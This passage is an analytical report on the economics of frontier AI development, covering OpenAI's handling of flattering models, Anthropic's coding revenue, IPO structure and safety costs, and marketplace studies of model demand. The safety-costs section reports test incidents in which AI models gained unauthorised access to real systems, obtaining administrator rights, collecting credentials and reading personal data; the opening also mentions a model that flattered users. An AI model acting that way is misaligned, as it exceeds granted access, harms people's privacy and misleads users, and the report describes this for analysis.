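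It is less certain that OpenAI will keep doing so when users object. GPT-5 flattered people less, and within a day of its launch users had persuaded the company to bring GPT-4o back. The October memo and the code red followed within four months. OpenAI was still working on the problem in August 2026. It said in *ChatGPT の GPT‑5.6 Sol を改善し、無料ユーザーの利用機会を拡大* (2026), the Japanese text of its announcement about Sol, that the updated model would offer a useful correction where simply agreeing would not help. That improvement went to Plus and Pro subscribers, a small minority of the people who ask ChatGPT for advice.

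## Anthropic: coding tools and revenue that depends on new models

Many of Anthropic's users are programmers whose employers pay by use, whereas most people use ChatGPT for everyday tasks and pay nothing. A more capable model can take over work that the previous one could not finish, so Anthropic should be the developer most likely to earn more as its models improve.

### Why coding turns capability into revenue

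Software is unusually easy to check. Most professional projects come with automated tests, small programs that confirm the code still does what it should. A coding agent, a model that works through a task in many steps with tools such as a text editor, can run those tests, read the error messages and try again. Buyers can tell within days whether a new model does better on their own code, which is much harder with marketing copy. AI developers can also use passed tests as a reward signal in training. The tests do miss some problems, such as security holes and unmaintainable code.

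Longer tasks use more tokens because, at each step, the agent sends the model the instructions and a record of everything it has done so far. If each step adds 2,000 tokens to the record, the model reads 110,000 tokens over 10 steps and 10.1 million over 100 steps, about 90 times as many. Suppliers charge much less for text the model has just read, so the bill grows more slowly than the token count, but still faster than the number of steps.

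The buyer saves most when the model finishes a job alone. Suppose, hypothetically, that a task takes 100 steps and that a single mistake the model cannot repair ruins it. A model that makes such a mistake in 2% of steps finishes 13% of its attempts (0.98 multiplied by itself 100 times). A model that makes one in 1% of steps finishes 37%. Suppose also that the task would take $400 of a programmer's time, that an attempt costs $20 in tokens and $50 in reviewing, and that the programmer does the job by hand whenever the model fails:

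expected saving = chance of success × 400 − tokens − 50

The weaker model loses the company $17 per task, while the better one saves it $76. Even if the weaker model were free, it would save only $3 per task.

On short tasks this advantage disappears. Take a five-step job worth $20, with $5 of reviewing. The weaker model succeeds 90% of the time and the better one 95%. If the weaker model is free and the better one costs $1, each saves about $13. Short coding tasks therefore have a good-enough threshold, as summarising an email does, and cheap models become good enough for longer tasks as they improve. To keep charging a premium, a developer has to keep making its models reliable on longer tasks. Real agents repair many of their own mistakes, so success falls less steeply with length than in this example, but the better model's advantage still grows as tasks get longer.

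The argument also applies to computer security, where an attack either works or fails. The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO* credited Anthropic's growth first to coding and then to Mythos, a model that had found more than 10,000 previously unknown vulnerabilities. Defenders will pay a lot for the ability to find such flaws, and attackers would too.

### Claude Code's growth

Anthropic launched its coding agent, Claude Code, in May 2025, according to an anonymous investment memo by Galileo Research (2026). It reached $1 billion in annualised revenue within six months, as Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (2026) reported, and more than $2.5 billion by February 2026. Both figures are unaudited run rates.

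The table shows them beside the company's total run rate. Mediafax's *Anthropic explodează* (2025), citing Reuters, gives the totals for spring 2025, and Futurum Group gives those from December 2025 to May 2026. Rzeczpospolita's *Nvidia, Microsoft i Google stawiają na Anthropica. Nadchodzi gigantyczny debiut na giełdzie* reports the October figure from the amended prospectus. The September figure is the October figure minus the $10 billion increase over the month.

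| Date | Claude Code, run rate ($bn) | Anthropic, run rate ($bn) |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | – | 2 |
| May 2025 | launch | 3 |
| November 2025 | 1 | – |
| December 2025 | – | 9 |
| February 2026 | 2.5 | 14 |
| March 2026 | – | 19 |
| April 2026 | – | 30 |
| May 2026 | – | 47 |
| July 2026 | – | 65 |
| September 2026 | – | 71 |
| October 2026 | – | 81 |

In February 2026, Claude Code brought in about 18% of Anthropic's revenue. Coding as a whole brought in more, because other companies pay to use Claude in their own coding tools through the API. The Irish Times' *The story of AI giant Anthropic in three numbers* (2026), first published by the *Financial Times*, attributed the company's surge in early 2026 to Claude Code. That is plausible, but Anthropic's total revenue more than tripled between February and May, and the company-wide figures do not show how much of the increase came from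 Claude Code.

Older figures suggest that better models won customers from OpenAI. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic lays the groundwork for $300Bn IPO* (2025) put Anthropic's share of business use at 32%, compared with 25% for OpenAI and 20% for Google. OpenAI had held 50% in 2023. Anthropic's share of coding was 42%. The article attributed the change to two models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7. The same percentages appeared in a July 2025 survey by Menlo Ventures, which invests in Anthropic, so they deserve some caution. But they fit the frontier view, which predicts that businesses will leave the best-known supplier when another has a better model.

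### Business customers and a few large buyers

More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses, according to MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration*. In the first half of 2026, 83% of revenue came from usage-based payments, and many large customers had no long-term contract. They can cut their spending by using Claude less. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) reported that some were already complaining about the cost by June 2026.

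In 2025, two customers accounted for nearly a quarter of Anthropic's revenue, according to Business Today's *Anthropic IPO*. In the first nine months of 2026, it took five customers to make up a quarter, and none accounted for more than 10%. Anthropic did not name the customers (Muppidi and Hirsch, *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic’s business after IPO announcement*, 2026).

The company is becoming less dependent on these buyers. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues, existential risks from AI* (2026) reported that customers outside the top five brought in 64% of revenue in the first quarter of 2026 and 79% in the third. Quarterly revenue from the top five rose from about $1.7 billion to $3.6 billion, while revenue from everyone else rose from $3.0 billion to $13.4 billion. The five may not have been the same companies in both quarters. Large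 buyers still have considerable influence because they can afford to test every new model on their own work, and one of them alone could move more than a billion dollars a year to a rival. This gives Anthropic the defensive motive described earlier.

### Does the money come from new models?

Anthropic acknowledged in its prospectus that releasing increasingly capable models is essential to attracting customers and increasing revenue, The Indian Express reported. Anthropic (2026) announced on 26 October that it had filed the prospectus publicly. Its release schedule fits that statement about revenue. The company launched Opus 4.6, then its most capable model on general sale, in February 2026, and followed it with Opus 4.7, 4.8, 5 and 5.5 by the end of September, a new version about every two months.

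Models less than six months old brought in more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the last quarter, according to a figure that Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* attributes to the prospectus. The article did not make clear whether this was the second quarter or the third. The figure could be read to mean that Anthropic would lose most of its sales within months if it stopped releasing models.

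However, growth alone could produce most of this figure. Suppose that no customer ever moved existing work to a newer model, and that every additional dollar went to whichever model was newest when the customer started spending it. Revenue from models more than six months old would then equal total revenue two quarters earlier:

share from newer models = 1 − (revenue two quarters earlier ÷ revenue now)

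Anthropic's revenue grew from about $2.05 billion in the last quarter of 2025 to $11.56 billion in the second quarter of 2026. If customers had kept spending that $2.05 billion on older models and all the growth had gone to newer ones, newer models would have brought in 82% of second-quarter revenue. The same calculation for the third quarter, starting from first-quarter revenue of $4.7 billion, gives 72%. For newer models to reach 80% in the third quarter, customers would have had to move about $1.3 billion, or 28%, of their first-quarter spending to them.

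New models may still be why customers spent so much more. A company might have tripled its use of Claude because Opus 5 could do things that Opus 4.6 could not, or because it gave Claude to three times as many programmers. The 80% figure would be the same in both cases. Six months is also a generous limit when Anthropic releases a new version every two months, since a customer two versions behind would still count as using a new model.

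Even when customers do switch, they may have several reasons. The new model may be better, Anthropic may have withdrawn the old one, or the new one may have become the default. The three reasons predict different patterns:

| Reason for switching | When spending moves | Customers who could keep the old model | Total spending per customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model is better | Within weeks of release | Most switch anyway | Rises as they give it new tasks |
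| Old model withdrawn | Shortly before the withdrawal date | Most stay as long as they can | Stays level, or falls if some leave |
| New model is the default | On the day the default changes | Most stay | Changes little |

An outsider would need daily revenue for each model and sales channel to tell these explanations apart, along with the dates on which Anthropic released each model, made it the default, announced its withdrawal and withdrew it. The split by channel is useful because developers who call Claude through the API name a model in each request and have to edit that name to switch, while people who use Anthropic's own applications may change models without noticing. If API customers switched as fast as application users while the old model was still available at the same price, the default could not be the main reason for switching.

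An experiment would be more convincing. For a month after a release, Anthropic could keep the old model as the default for a random 5% of accounts while letting them switch. Comparing total spending per account in the two groups would measure the default's effect on revenue, including any business lost to rivals. If accounts with the new default spent 8% more, for example, that would be worth about $5 billion a year at July's run rate. The comparison would understate the value of the model itself, because some accounts in the small group would switch to it. Anthropic could correct for this by dividing the difference in spending by the difference in the share of accounts using the new model.

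### The slower third quarter

Anthropic's revenue growth slowed even though it released new models throughout the summer of 2026, which needs explaining if better models bring more revenue. Quarterly growth fell from 144% to 47%. The Irish Times reported an estimate by the analyst Henry Blodget that monthly growth had dropped from 88% in February to 4% in September.

One explanation is that the new models were not much better than the alternatives. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that people disliked Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5, that Fable, another Claude model, had problems with data retention, and that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was impressive. Astra came out only in September, so it can explain little of what happened in July and August. But on the whole this explanation supports the idea that customers pay for capability, because it implies that a new model does not attract them if a rival's does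 the job better.

Lower prices explain only a small part of the slowdown. Nolan reported that price reductions and contractual discounts reduced third-quarter revenue by about $600 million compared with the second quarter. If Anthropic had sold the same amount without them, revenue would have grown by 52% instead of 47%. But it would have sold less at higher prices, so this difference probably overstates the effect of lower prices on growth.

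Anthropic mentioned seasonality, since businesses use less software when staff are on holiday. The Irish Times objected that seasonal patterns normally show up in mature businesses, not in ones growing this fast. But rapid growth can hide a summer dip one year, and the dip can become visible the next year, when growth has slowed for other reasons. A growth rate also gets harder to sustain as revenue rises. Growing another 144% would have meant adding $16.6 billion in one quarter, more than Anthropic's revenue for the first half of the year.

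In October the run rate rose by $10 billion, or about 14%, far more than in September. Anthropic had released Opus 5.5 in late September, and Mowshowitz had predicted that it would restore the company's growth. But the holidays were also over, and according to Yeni Şafak, Anthropic had cut Opus prices by 20% in September. Any of these could explain the faster growth. To separate them, one could check whether spending rose mainly among customers who adopted Opus 5.5, and whether it rose after allowing for the lower price.

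Anthropic argued in the prospectus that cheaper models need not reduce revenue. It said one of its latest models completed tasks for 40% less than its predecessor. At that discount, customers would have to run 67% more tasks for revenue to stay the same. As evidence that they might, it cited a price cut on a model it had launched in November 2025, after which quarterly growth rose from 48% to 132%. The example does not show how much of that growth came from the lower price, because the model was also new and Claude Code was growing quickly in the same months.

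### What safety measures cost

Anthropic warned investors that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains" relative to competitors without similar constraints, Yeni Şafak reported. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic had already delayed the first stage of training for an advanced new model by more than a month while it improved its protection against theft.

Anthropic also suspended some cybersecurity tests and higher-risk training exercises after four of its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The models' exercises lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours and ran in an environment that should have had no internet connection. In one case, an early model gained administrator access, collected credentials, changed settings and read someone's personal information. The company blamed a misconfigured testing environment and found no evidence that the models had deliberately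 evaded oversight. But the incidents involved much the same ability that sells Claude Code, which is working for many hours with real tools and little supervision. As models improve at this, Anthropic earns more from them, but a similar error can also do more damage.

If the entire $10 billion increase in October's run rate came from Opus 5.5, releasing the model a month later would have cost Anthropic roughly $800 million in sales, or 5% of a quarter's revenue. This estimate is almost certainly too high, for the reasons above. A delay also shortens the model's lead over cheaper competitors, because they keep working in the meantime. In the first section's example, a $3 billion model with a four-month lead had to add $18 billion in annualised revenue to break even. If a month's delay cut the lead to three months, it would have to add $24 billion.

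Dario Amodei has argued that safety and sales support each other. In December 2025 he told Fortune that businesses want models that are easy to control and understand, according to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025). His argument is convincing for some kinds of safety, since a bank will not give an agent access to its systems if the agent sometimes ignores instructions. But customers have much less reason to pay for measures that mainly protect other people, such as preventing the theft of a model or stopping criminals from using it.

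Anthropic estimated that 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers it later found to have broken its usage policies or commercial terms, The Indian Express reported. That is $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. The company keeps billing these customers while it investigates them, so faster enforcement would reduce its sales. The figure includes breaches of commercial terms as well as dangerous uses, and the dangerous share may be small. Anthropic expects the percentage to fall as enforcement improves.

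### AI that helps build AI

Better coding models also help Anthropic build the next model. In September 2026, Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to the company's codebase, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic's core business plan is "closing the loop", meaning recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable AI systems. By his reading, Anthropic claims it will lose to rivals if it does not achieve this.

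Rijo found that Anthropic had added a statement to the risk factors in its 2 November amendment that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". The definition comes from the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets the safeguards its models require, and meeting it would bring further safety requirements. Anthropic therefore had some reason not to exaggerate, although claiming that AI is about to speed up its research also makes the company more attractive to investors.

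The share of code that Claude writes is a poor measure of how much faster research has become. If writing code takes 30% of a research project's time and Claude does it instantly, the project still takes 70% as long, so research runs only about 1.4 times as fast. The rest of the time goes into choosing experiments, waiting for them to run and interpreting the results. Claude would have to take over much of that work too before research became dramatically faster.

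Even a modest gain strengthens the incentive to build better coding models, because Anthropic benefits both when customers pay for them and when its own staff use them. The benefit from internal use does not depend on the market, and Anthropic could use a new model in its own research for months before anyone outside the company did. A safety measure that holds back a coding model would therefore also slow work on the next one. The Responsible Scaling Policy adds requirements when the benefit from internal use becomes largest, so the company gives up the most by following them.

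### The listing and control of the company

By 17 November 2026, Nasdaq had approved Anthropic's shares for listing, and the company was offering 825 million of them at $70 to $78 each, according to its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The top of that range implied a value of about $1.4 trillion. Rzeczpospolita reported that Anthropic planned to set the price on 18 November and begin trading the next day. Seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and an arm of the chipmaker TSMC, agreed to buy $26 billion of shares at the offer price, according to dpa-AFX's *Anthropic Sets IPO Price Range At $70-$78 Per Share; Launches Roadshow* (2026). Several of them sell Anthropic chips or computing power, so they profit when it trains larger models. Their shares generally carry no voting rights.

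Anthropic divides ownership and control among five classes of stock:

| Class | Holder | Voting power | Share in profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and others | One vote per share | Yes |
| N | Mostly business partners | None, except where the law requires it | Yes |
| F | The seven co-founders, through one company | 50.1% of votes on general matters | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
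| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

The Long-Term Benefit Trust's trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic and have expertise in fields such as AI safety and national security. The trust is meant to help balance profit against the company's stated public purpose. The founders' votes decide who fills the remaining board seats. According to Mowshowitz, the founders can also overrule the trust if the employees side with them, and the trust would gain real control only after enough founders had left. He thought the trust looked good for corporate governance but not designed for AI safety.

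Outside shareholders therefore cannot vote to make Anthropic release models faster, but they can sell their shares. A lower share price would hurt employees who are paid partly in stock, and it would make new capital more expensive for a company with nearly $900 billion in spending commitments, mostly for computing power. Dario and Daniela Amodei also receive a substantial part of their pay in stock and options, so they would lose money if a slowdown lowered the share price.

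The founders have enough votes to accept that cost, but they kept releasing models quickly in the autumn of 2026. Anthropic launched Opus 5.5 in September, after Dario Amodei called on AI developers to slow the release of new capabilities. On 16 November, two days before it planned to price its shares, it introduced Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. It said that both had passed rigorous safety tests and that it had developed new tools to monitor them after release.

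## Developers buying through model marketplaces: which models they choose and pay for

A marketplace that sells many companies' models has records of what customers spent with each company and which models they turned down, which Anthropic's sales figures do not show. OpenRouter, the leading marketplace, opened in 2023 and gives developers access to more than 400 models through one API and account. A developer names a model in each request, and OpenRouter passes the request to a company that runs that model. Developers pay that company's price, plus a 5.5% fee when they buy credits.

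Developers on OpenRouter can switch to a rival's model by changing the model name in their software, without the new account and API changes that switching normally requires. The website lists every model's price, speed and popularity. Customers can adopt the most capable model soon after its release, or look for the cheapest one that does the job. Their choices are therefore a good test of whether buyers keep paying for greater capability or stop once a model is good enough.

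The marketplace sells closed models, such as Claude, which only the developer and its partners can run. It also sells open-weight (or "open") models, whose parameters anyone can download. Companies called hosts run open models on their own machines and charge for access. By late 2025, some open models had more than 20 competing hosts.

### Five studies of one marketplace

*Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) was an early study that used figures copied from OpenRouter's website. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) was a larger study that added data from Microsoft's cloud service, Azure. A later version with the same main title (Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis, 2026), published in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, used OpenRouter data alone. *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) compared open and closed models. OpenRouter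 gave two other teams access to its internal records for *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) and *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026).

| Study | Period | Data |
|---|---|---|
| Fradkin | January to April 2025 | Daily tokens for 249 models |
| Demirer and colleagues | July 2023 to December 2025 | Daily prices, and daily tokens from January 2025; use by individual firms on Azure to June 2025 |
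| Nagle and Yue | May to September 2025 | Daily tokens and prices for each model, matched to test scores |
| Aubakirova and colleagues | November 2024 to November 2025 | Records of more than 100 trillion tokens, without the text |
| Borri and colleagues | January 2024 to April 2026 | Daily use and spending by millions of anonymous accounts, 380 trillion tokens in all |

Some of these researchers have commercial ties. Aubakirova and colleagues work for OpenRouter or Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invested in OpenRouter. Fradkin also has a post at Amazon, and two co-authors on the larger study work at Microsoft.

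OpenRouter handles a small part of the market. Nagle and Yue estimated its 2025 share at 0.3% to 1.06%, depending on whether they compared it with a survey of business spending, Google's token count or OpenAI's API revenue. Borri and colleagues estimated that it handled about 2% of the world's monthly tokens in May 2026. That estimate is rough because it relies on a figure Google disclosed and a guess at everyone else's use.

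OpenRouter's data probably exaggerate how readily the average business would change models. Many of its customers are young companies or individual programmers, and all of them chose a service designed to make switching easy. Large companies with strict security rules often buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, and the data leave out open models that companies run on their own machines.

### What happens when a new model arrives

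Fradkin tracked daily use around three model releases in early 2025. Use of each new model jumped immediately and levelled off within a few weeks, but the models differed in where that use came from.

When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 24 February, use of its predecessor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fell by nearly as much as use of the new model rose. Use of GPT-4o and DeepSeek's models did not obviously change. The same thing happened in May, when Anthropic launched Claude 4 Sonnet at the same price as 3.7, although Demirer and colleagues found that many users stayed with 3.7.

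Anthropic's revenue figures don't show whether customers choose its new models or simply receive them as the default. OpenRouter's traffic helps answer this. Its customers name the model they want, so many of them evidently chose the new one. The evidence isn't conclusive, because much of this traffic comes through coding tools such as Cline and Roo Code, whose makers can change the model they recommend.

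Fast switching supports the frontier view, but switching within one family of models adds little revenue because sales of the new model replace sales of the old one (the replacement effect). The new model pays for itself only if customers give it more work or would otherwise have left.

Developers using Claude did not seem to be leaving it quickly in the spring of 2025. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, released in late March, scored 72.9% on a coding test, compared with 60.4% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet without its reasoning mode. It also cost $1.25 per million input tokens, compared with $3 for Claude. Gemini gained users fast, but Claude stayed ahead of it. The comparison is short and imperfect because Fradkin's data end on 11 April and Google limited how much developers could use the early version. Still, it suggests that an AI developer with loyal customers can fall behind on tests for a few weeks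 without losing most of its business.

The third release, Gemini 2.0 Flash, was fast and cheap but much less capable than the frontier models. Its use soon exceeded that of every model Fradkin compared it with, and use of those models did not visibly decline. He concluded that it had greatly expanded the market. If he is right, a cheap model created new demand, which fits the threshold view better than the frontier view.

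However, OpenRouter was growing so fast that a model could lose customers to a rival and still show steady use. Total use rose from about 50 billion tokens a day in January 2025 to more than 250 billion in April. Demirer and colleagues looked for unusual jumps in total use around major model releases and found only one, in late August 2025, when Elon Musk's xAI released a cheap coding model called Grok Code Fast 1. Any new demand that Gemini 2.0 Flash created was too small to stand out from the overall growth.

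Over longer periods, customers switched to newer models. None of the ten most popular models of December 2025 had existed in February. They accounted for about 30% of use in September and about 60% in December. Anthropic, Google and xAI each led the marketplace at some point in the year. A developer that stopped releasing models would have lost most of its sales there within a year, which is a strong defensive reason to keep releasing them.

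Aubakirova and colleagues argue that some early customers are much less likely to switch to another model. About 40% of people who started using Gemini 2.5 Pro in June 2025, or Claude 4 Sonnet in May, were still using it in the fifth month, well above the rate for people who joined later. Their explanation is that each new frontier model solves a few problems that no earlier model could, and the customers who had those problems build their software around it and stay. They found no such group for Gemini 2.0 Flash or Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which they say went straight into the "good enough" market.

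If this is right, being first with a new ability is worth a lot more than matching it later, and developers have good reason to race. But GPT-4o mini, one of the study's clearest examples, kept its first customers for a long time even though it was a small, cheap model. Early customers may also be more committed for other reasons, such as having a product to run rather than experimenting. And since the study measures retention separately for each model, a customer who upgraded to the next Claude would count as lost even though Anthropic had kept them.

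### How much capability developers buy

Demirer and colleagues measured capability with an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis that combines eight tests of knowledge, reasoning and programming. On their scale, GPT-4 scores 0.24 and the best models of December 2025 score above 0.7. When all the tokens OpenRouter handled are ranked by the score of the model that processed them, the median score rose from 0.30 in January 2025 to 0.44 at the end of the year.

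Customers therefore used much better models by December, but few used the best. About nine tenths of tokens came from models scoring 0.6 or less. The median score was also close to that of newly released models, so the typical customer kept up with the typical new model but not with the frontier.

The average price per token stayed roughly level during 2025, at about $1 per million tokens of input and $2 to $4 per million tokens of output, even though the price of any given level of capability fell steeply. The journal version of the study, as quoted in the newsletter post *LLMs werden radikal billiger*, concludes that firms are "upgrading to more capable models as prices fall", as buyers of personal computers once did.

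That is probably true of many firms, but an average can stay level for other reasons. If existing customers all moved to cheaper models while new customers arrived with harder work and paid more, the average price and average capability could look the same as if everybody had upgraded. The website figures do not track individual customers, so this remains possible.

Demand for capability varied widely by task. In the month to early December 2025, programming requests went to models with an average score of 0.51, compared with 0.47 for science, 0.37 for trivia and 0.32 for translation. Programming was also by far the largest category, with nearly half of all tokens. When Anthropic released a better model, programmers adopted it almost immediately, while marketing and trivia users were still using older versions of Gemini at the end of the year.

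Customers paid an average of $1.40 per million input tokens for search engine optimisation, $0.17 for translation and $0.16 for legal work. Demirer and colleagues interpret such gaps as differences in willingness to pay, but a low price may only mean that a good cheap model exists. Legal users paid the least although they were among the quickest to adopt new models, and they might have paid much more if they had needed to.

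These results support the earlier suggestion that each view of demand is right about some buyers. Models seem to have become good enough at translation that a developer would earn little from one that translates slightly better. They had not reached that point in programming by the end of 2025. Because programming is such a large share of use, a developer can have a strong incentive to improve its best model even when most other customers are satisfied.

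### Why most customers paid more than they had to

Demirer and colleagues compared 152 models and found that open models cost about 87% less than closed ones (the study rounds this to 90%), after accounting for differences in capability, the length of text they could process, age and developer. Competition explains much of the gap, because anyone with enough chips can sell access to an open model, while a closed model's developer sets one price and usually keeps it.

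Open models still handled only a minority of tokens. Nagle and Yue found that they accounted for 20.7% of tokens and 4.2% of revenue between May and September 2025. Aubakirova and colleagues put the open models' share of tokens at about a third late in the year. Demirer and colleagues give inconsistent figures. They write in their introduction that the share never reached 30%, but report in their detailed results that it rose from 25% in January to 45% in August and fell back to 25% by December.

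Over half of all open-model use was for roleplay and storytelling, according to Aubakirova and colleagues, whereas more than 80% of Claude use was for programming and technology. Much of the demand for open models therefore came from people who wanted entertainment at a low price. One exception was Qwen, the Chinese company Alibaba's open models, where programming accounted for 40% to 60% of the tokens going to them.

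Differences in the tasks developers use models for do not fully explain their preference for closed models. Nagle and Yue compared models with similar prices and test scores in July 2025 and found that open models were used 63% to 88% less than closed ones. Qwen 235B, an open model, scored higher than OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on graduate-level science questions (75% to 67%) and programming problems (52% to 46%). Developers still used GPT-4.1 far more, although it cost $2.00 per million tokens and Qwen cost $0.18.

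Nagle and Yue estimated how much customers would have saved by switching from closed models to open ones. For each week of the summer of 2025, they identified closed models that had an open rival with a higher test score and a lower price, then calculated the savings from moving all of customers' work to the open model. The savings came to between 57% and 80% of everything customers spent on OpenRouter, with a median of 70.6%.

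Applying the 70.6% savings rate to the whole market gives estimated savings of $24.8 billion a year. This assumes API spending of $35.1 billion in 2025, projected from a survey-based estimate by Menlo Ventures. The lowest and highest savings rates give $20.1 billion and $28.1 billion for the same market size. Two larger estimates of the market, based on Google's token count and OpenAI's API revenue, give savings between $24.5 billion and $48.3 billion.

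The calculation relies heavily on a small sample. OpenRouter's annual revenue in the study is $182 million, so each dollar spent there represents about $190 spent elsewhere. Nagle and Yue think this sample makes their estimate too low, since OpenRouter's customers are probably more open to alternatives than other buyers. But large companies may have better reasons to use closed models, such as security reviews and support contracts. If so, switching would involve costs that the price difference doesn't include.

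More seriously, two models with the same test score may not be equally useful. In the earlier coding example, a model that made half as many irreparable mistakes per step finished nearly three times as many long tasks, a difference that short test questions can miss. The calculation also assumes that both models use the same number of tokens for a job, but some models write far more than others to reach an answer.

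Nagle and Yue acknowledge that price and test scores leave out much of what customers care about, and they describe the $24.8 billion as the value buyers place on everything else. That includes real quality differences, but also brand, habit and reluctance to use Chinese models. These reasons for paying more have different effects on the incentive to build better systems. If customers pay extra because Claude is more reliable on long tasks, Anthropic has to keep improving it to earn the premium. If they pay out of habit, the premium would continue for a while even if Anthropic stopped improving Claude.

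The two researchers also estimated the reverse case, in which open models did not exist in 2025. If open-model users had instead bought the cheapest closed models that were at least as good, total spending would have risen by only 1.0% to 3.5%. Most of them could have found a cheap closed model, such as the smallest versions of Gemini, because the large developers already sold cheap models as well as expensive ones.

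### What a price cut does to spending

A developer that wants more revenue can lower the price of its current model instead of building a better one. This works if the price elasticity of demand is above one, because use then grows by proportionally more than the price falls, and total spending rises.

Comparing different models is a poor way to estimate the price elasticity of demand, because better models tend to cost more and attract more use. Demirer and colleagues instead compared hosts of the same open model. If one host lowers its price for a DeepSeek model one day and the others do not, any change in its share of that day's use is unlikely to come from a difference in quality. They estimated an elasticity of 1.11 from 32,539 daily observations, after adjusting for lasting differences between hosts. A simpler calculation gave 1.08.

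With an elasticity of 1.1, the effect of a price change is:

new use ÷ old use = (new price ÷ old price)^−1.1

Suppose a host charges $1 per million tokens and sells 100 million tokens a day, earning $100. If it cuts the price by 10%, to 90 cents, use rises by about 12%, to 112.3 million tokens, and revenue rises by about 1%, to $101. But if each million tokens costs 50 cents to serve, the host's gross profit falls from $50 a day to $45. Halving the price to 50 cents would raise revenue by only 7% and leave no gross profit.

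The estimate's margin of error runs from about 0.7 to 1.5, so the same 10% cut could reduce revenue by about 3% or increase it by about 6%. OpenRouter's software may also contribute to the result, because it automatically sends requests to cheaper hosts when customers do not choose one.

The elasticity for the whole market must be smaller. A host that lowers its price takes customers from other hosts of the same model, but if every host and developer lowered prices together, they could gain only work that people weren't already giving to a model. If the market's elasticity were 0.8, a general price cut of 10% would increase use by 9% and reduce total spending by 2%. Demirer and colleagues therefore doubt that cheaper AI raises total spending in the short run, an effect called the Jevons paradox.

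Aubakirova and colleagues found an even weaker relationship between price and use. Across all the models on OpenRouter, those priced 10% lower were used only 0.5% to 0.7% more. This result comes from comparing popular expensive models with obscure cheap ones, so it doesn't measure how a model's use would change if its own price changed. Claude, for example, can be both more expensive and more popular than a small open model because it is better.

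If a price cut on an unchanged model adds almost nothing to revenue, a developer has more to gain from selling a better model at the old price. Developers of closed models mostly did this in 2025. Closed models changed price in 0.9% of weeks, weighted by use, compared with 10.5% for open models, and new versions usually cost about the same as the ones they replaced. But the estimate of how demand responds to price comes entirely from open models, and customers of Claude or GPT may respond differently.

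Short-run estimates are also a weak guide to what lower prices do over several years. A company needs months to notice that prices have fallen for good, build a new product around cheap tokens and find customers for it. The journal version of the study, as quoted in *KI ist anders*, describes the applications that turn models into usable products as still "in their infancy" outside a few industries. If the long-run elasticity were 2, for instance, a 10% price cut would raise use by 23% and spending by 11%.

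The estimate itself is weak evidence that customers respond more strongly to price over time. A seller facing a constant elasticity of 1.11 would maximize profit by charging about ten times its costs, but Nagle and Yue describe competition among hosts of open models pushing prices down towards cost. Hosts presumably know that customers will tolerate a high price for a day but not for a year.

Borri and colleagues report that weekly use of OpenRouter rose from 11.4 billion tokens in January 2024 to 15.6 trillion in April 2026, nearly 1,400 times as much. Prices fell enormously over that time, but models also improved, the marketplace gained customers, and agents began using far more tokens per task, so crediting all the growth to lower prices would greatly overstate their effect.

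The elasticity formula gives a rough test of Anthropic's claim to investors that a model which completes tasks for 40% less won't necessarily reduce revenue. With an elasticity of 1.1, customers would run 75% more tasks and revenue would rise by 5%. With an elasticity of 0.8, revenue would fall by about 10%.

### Buying from several developers at once

How exposed a developer is to a rival's release depends partly on whether its customers already use the rival. Borri and colleagues found that the average OpenRouter account used more than five models, and that 70% of accounts used at least two providers. Some of these models would be successive versions of the same one, since the study counts each version separately and covers more than two years.

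Fradkin found a similar mixture of models within single applications. In April 2025, people using the coding tools Cline and Roo Code relied most on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro, and also made substantial use of DeepSeek and an early version of GPT-4.1. Users of the chat application SillyTavern preferred DeepSeek and Claude, while Shapes Inc, another chat application, ran mainly on Gemini 2.0 Flash and a small Llama model, both cheap and fast.

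Firms using models through Microsoft's Azure were much less likely to spread their work across several. In mid-2023, more than three quarters of them used only one model in a given month, and by mid-2025 slightly over half did. Most of the firms that used several still gave more than 90% of their work to one. Demirer and colleagues think these firms were mainly experimenting and had not settled on different models for different jobs.

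Some of the contrast between Azure and OpenRouter comes from how the studies counted, since Azure offered mostly OpenAI's models and its figures cover one month at a time. But Azure's customers probably include more large, established companies, which matter more to developers' revenue than the enthusiasts on OpenRouter. A new model might win an OpenRouter customer within days, while an Azure customer may test it on a small amount of work and keep using its current model for the rest, which gives the current model's developer time to respond.

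### Tokens and spending in 2026

Open models went from a minority of OpenRouter's traffic to most of it in 2026. Minevich (2026) reported in *The AI ‘death zone’ is here* that Chinese models, most of them open, accounted for more than 60% of the marketplace's tokens that summer. In July they took all five top positions for the first time, led by a model from the phone maker Xiaomi. American models' share of tokens fell from about 70% a year earlier to about 30%. Chinese models also accounted for 58% of the tokens used by American firms on OpenRouter.

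According to Minevich, an investor who advises AI start-ups, Anthropic had about 12% of the tokens but received roughly half of all spending. He took these figures from an analysis he does not name, so they are less reliable than the academic studies' results. They are still plausible, because in one week of September 2025 Anthropic took in $2.70 million of the roughly $4.34 million that Nagle and Yue recorded for the ten largest developers, or 62%.

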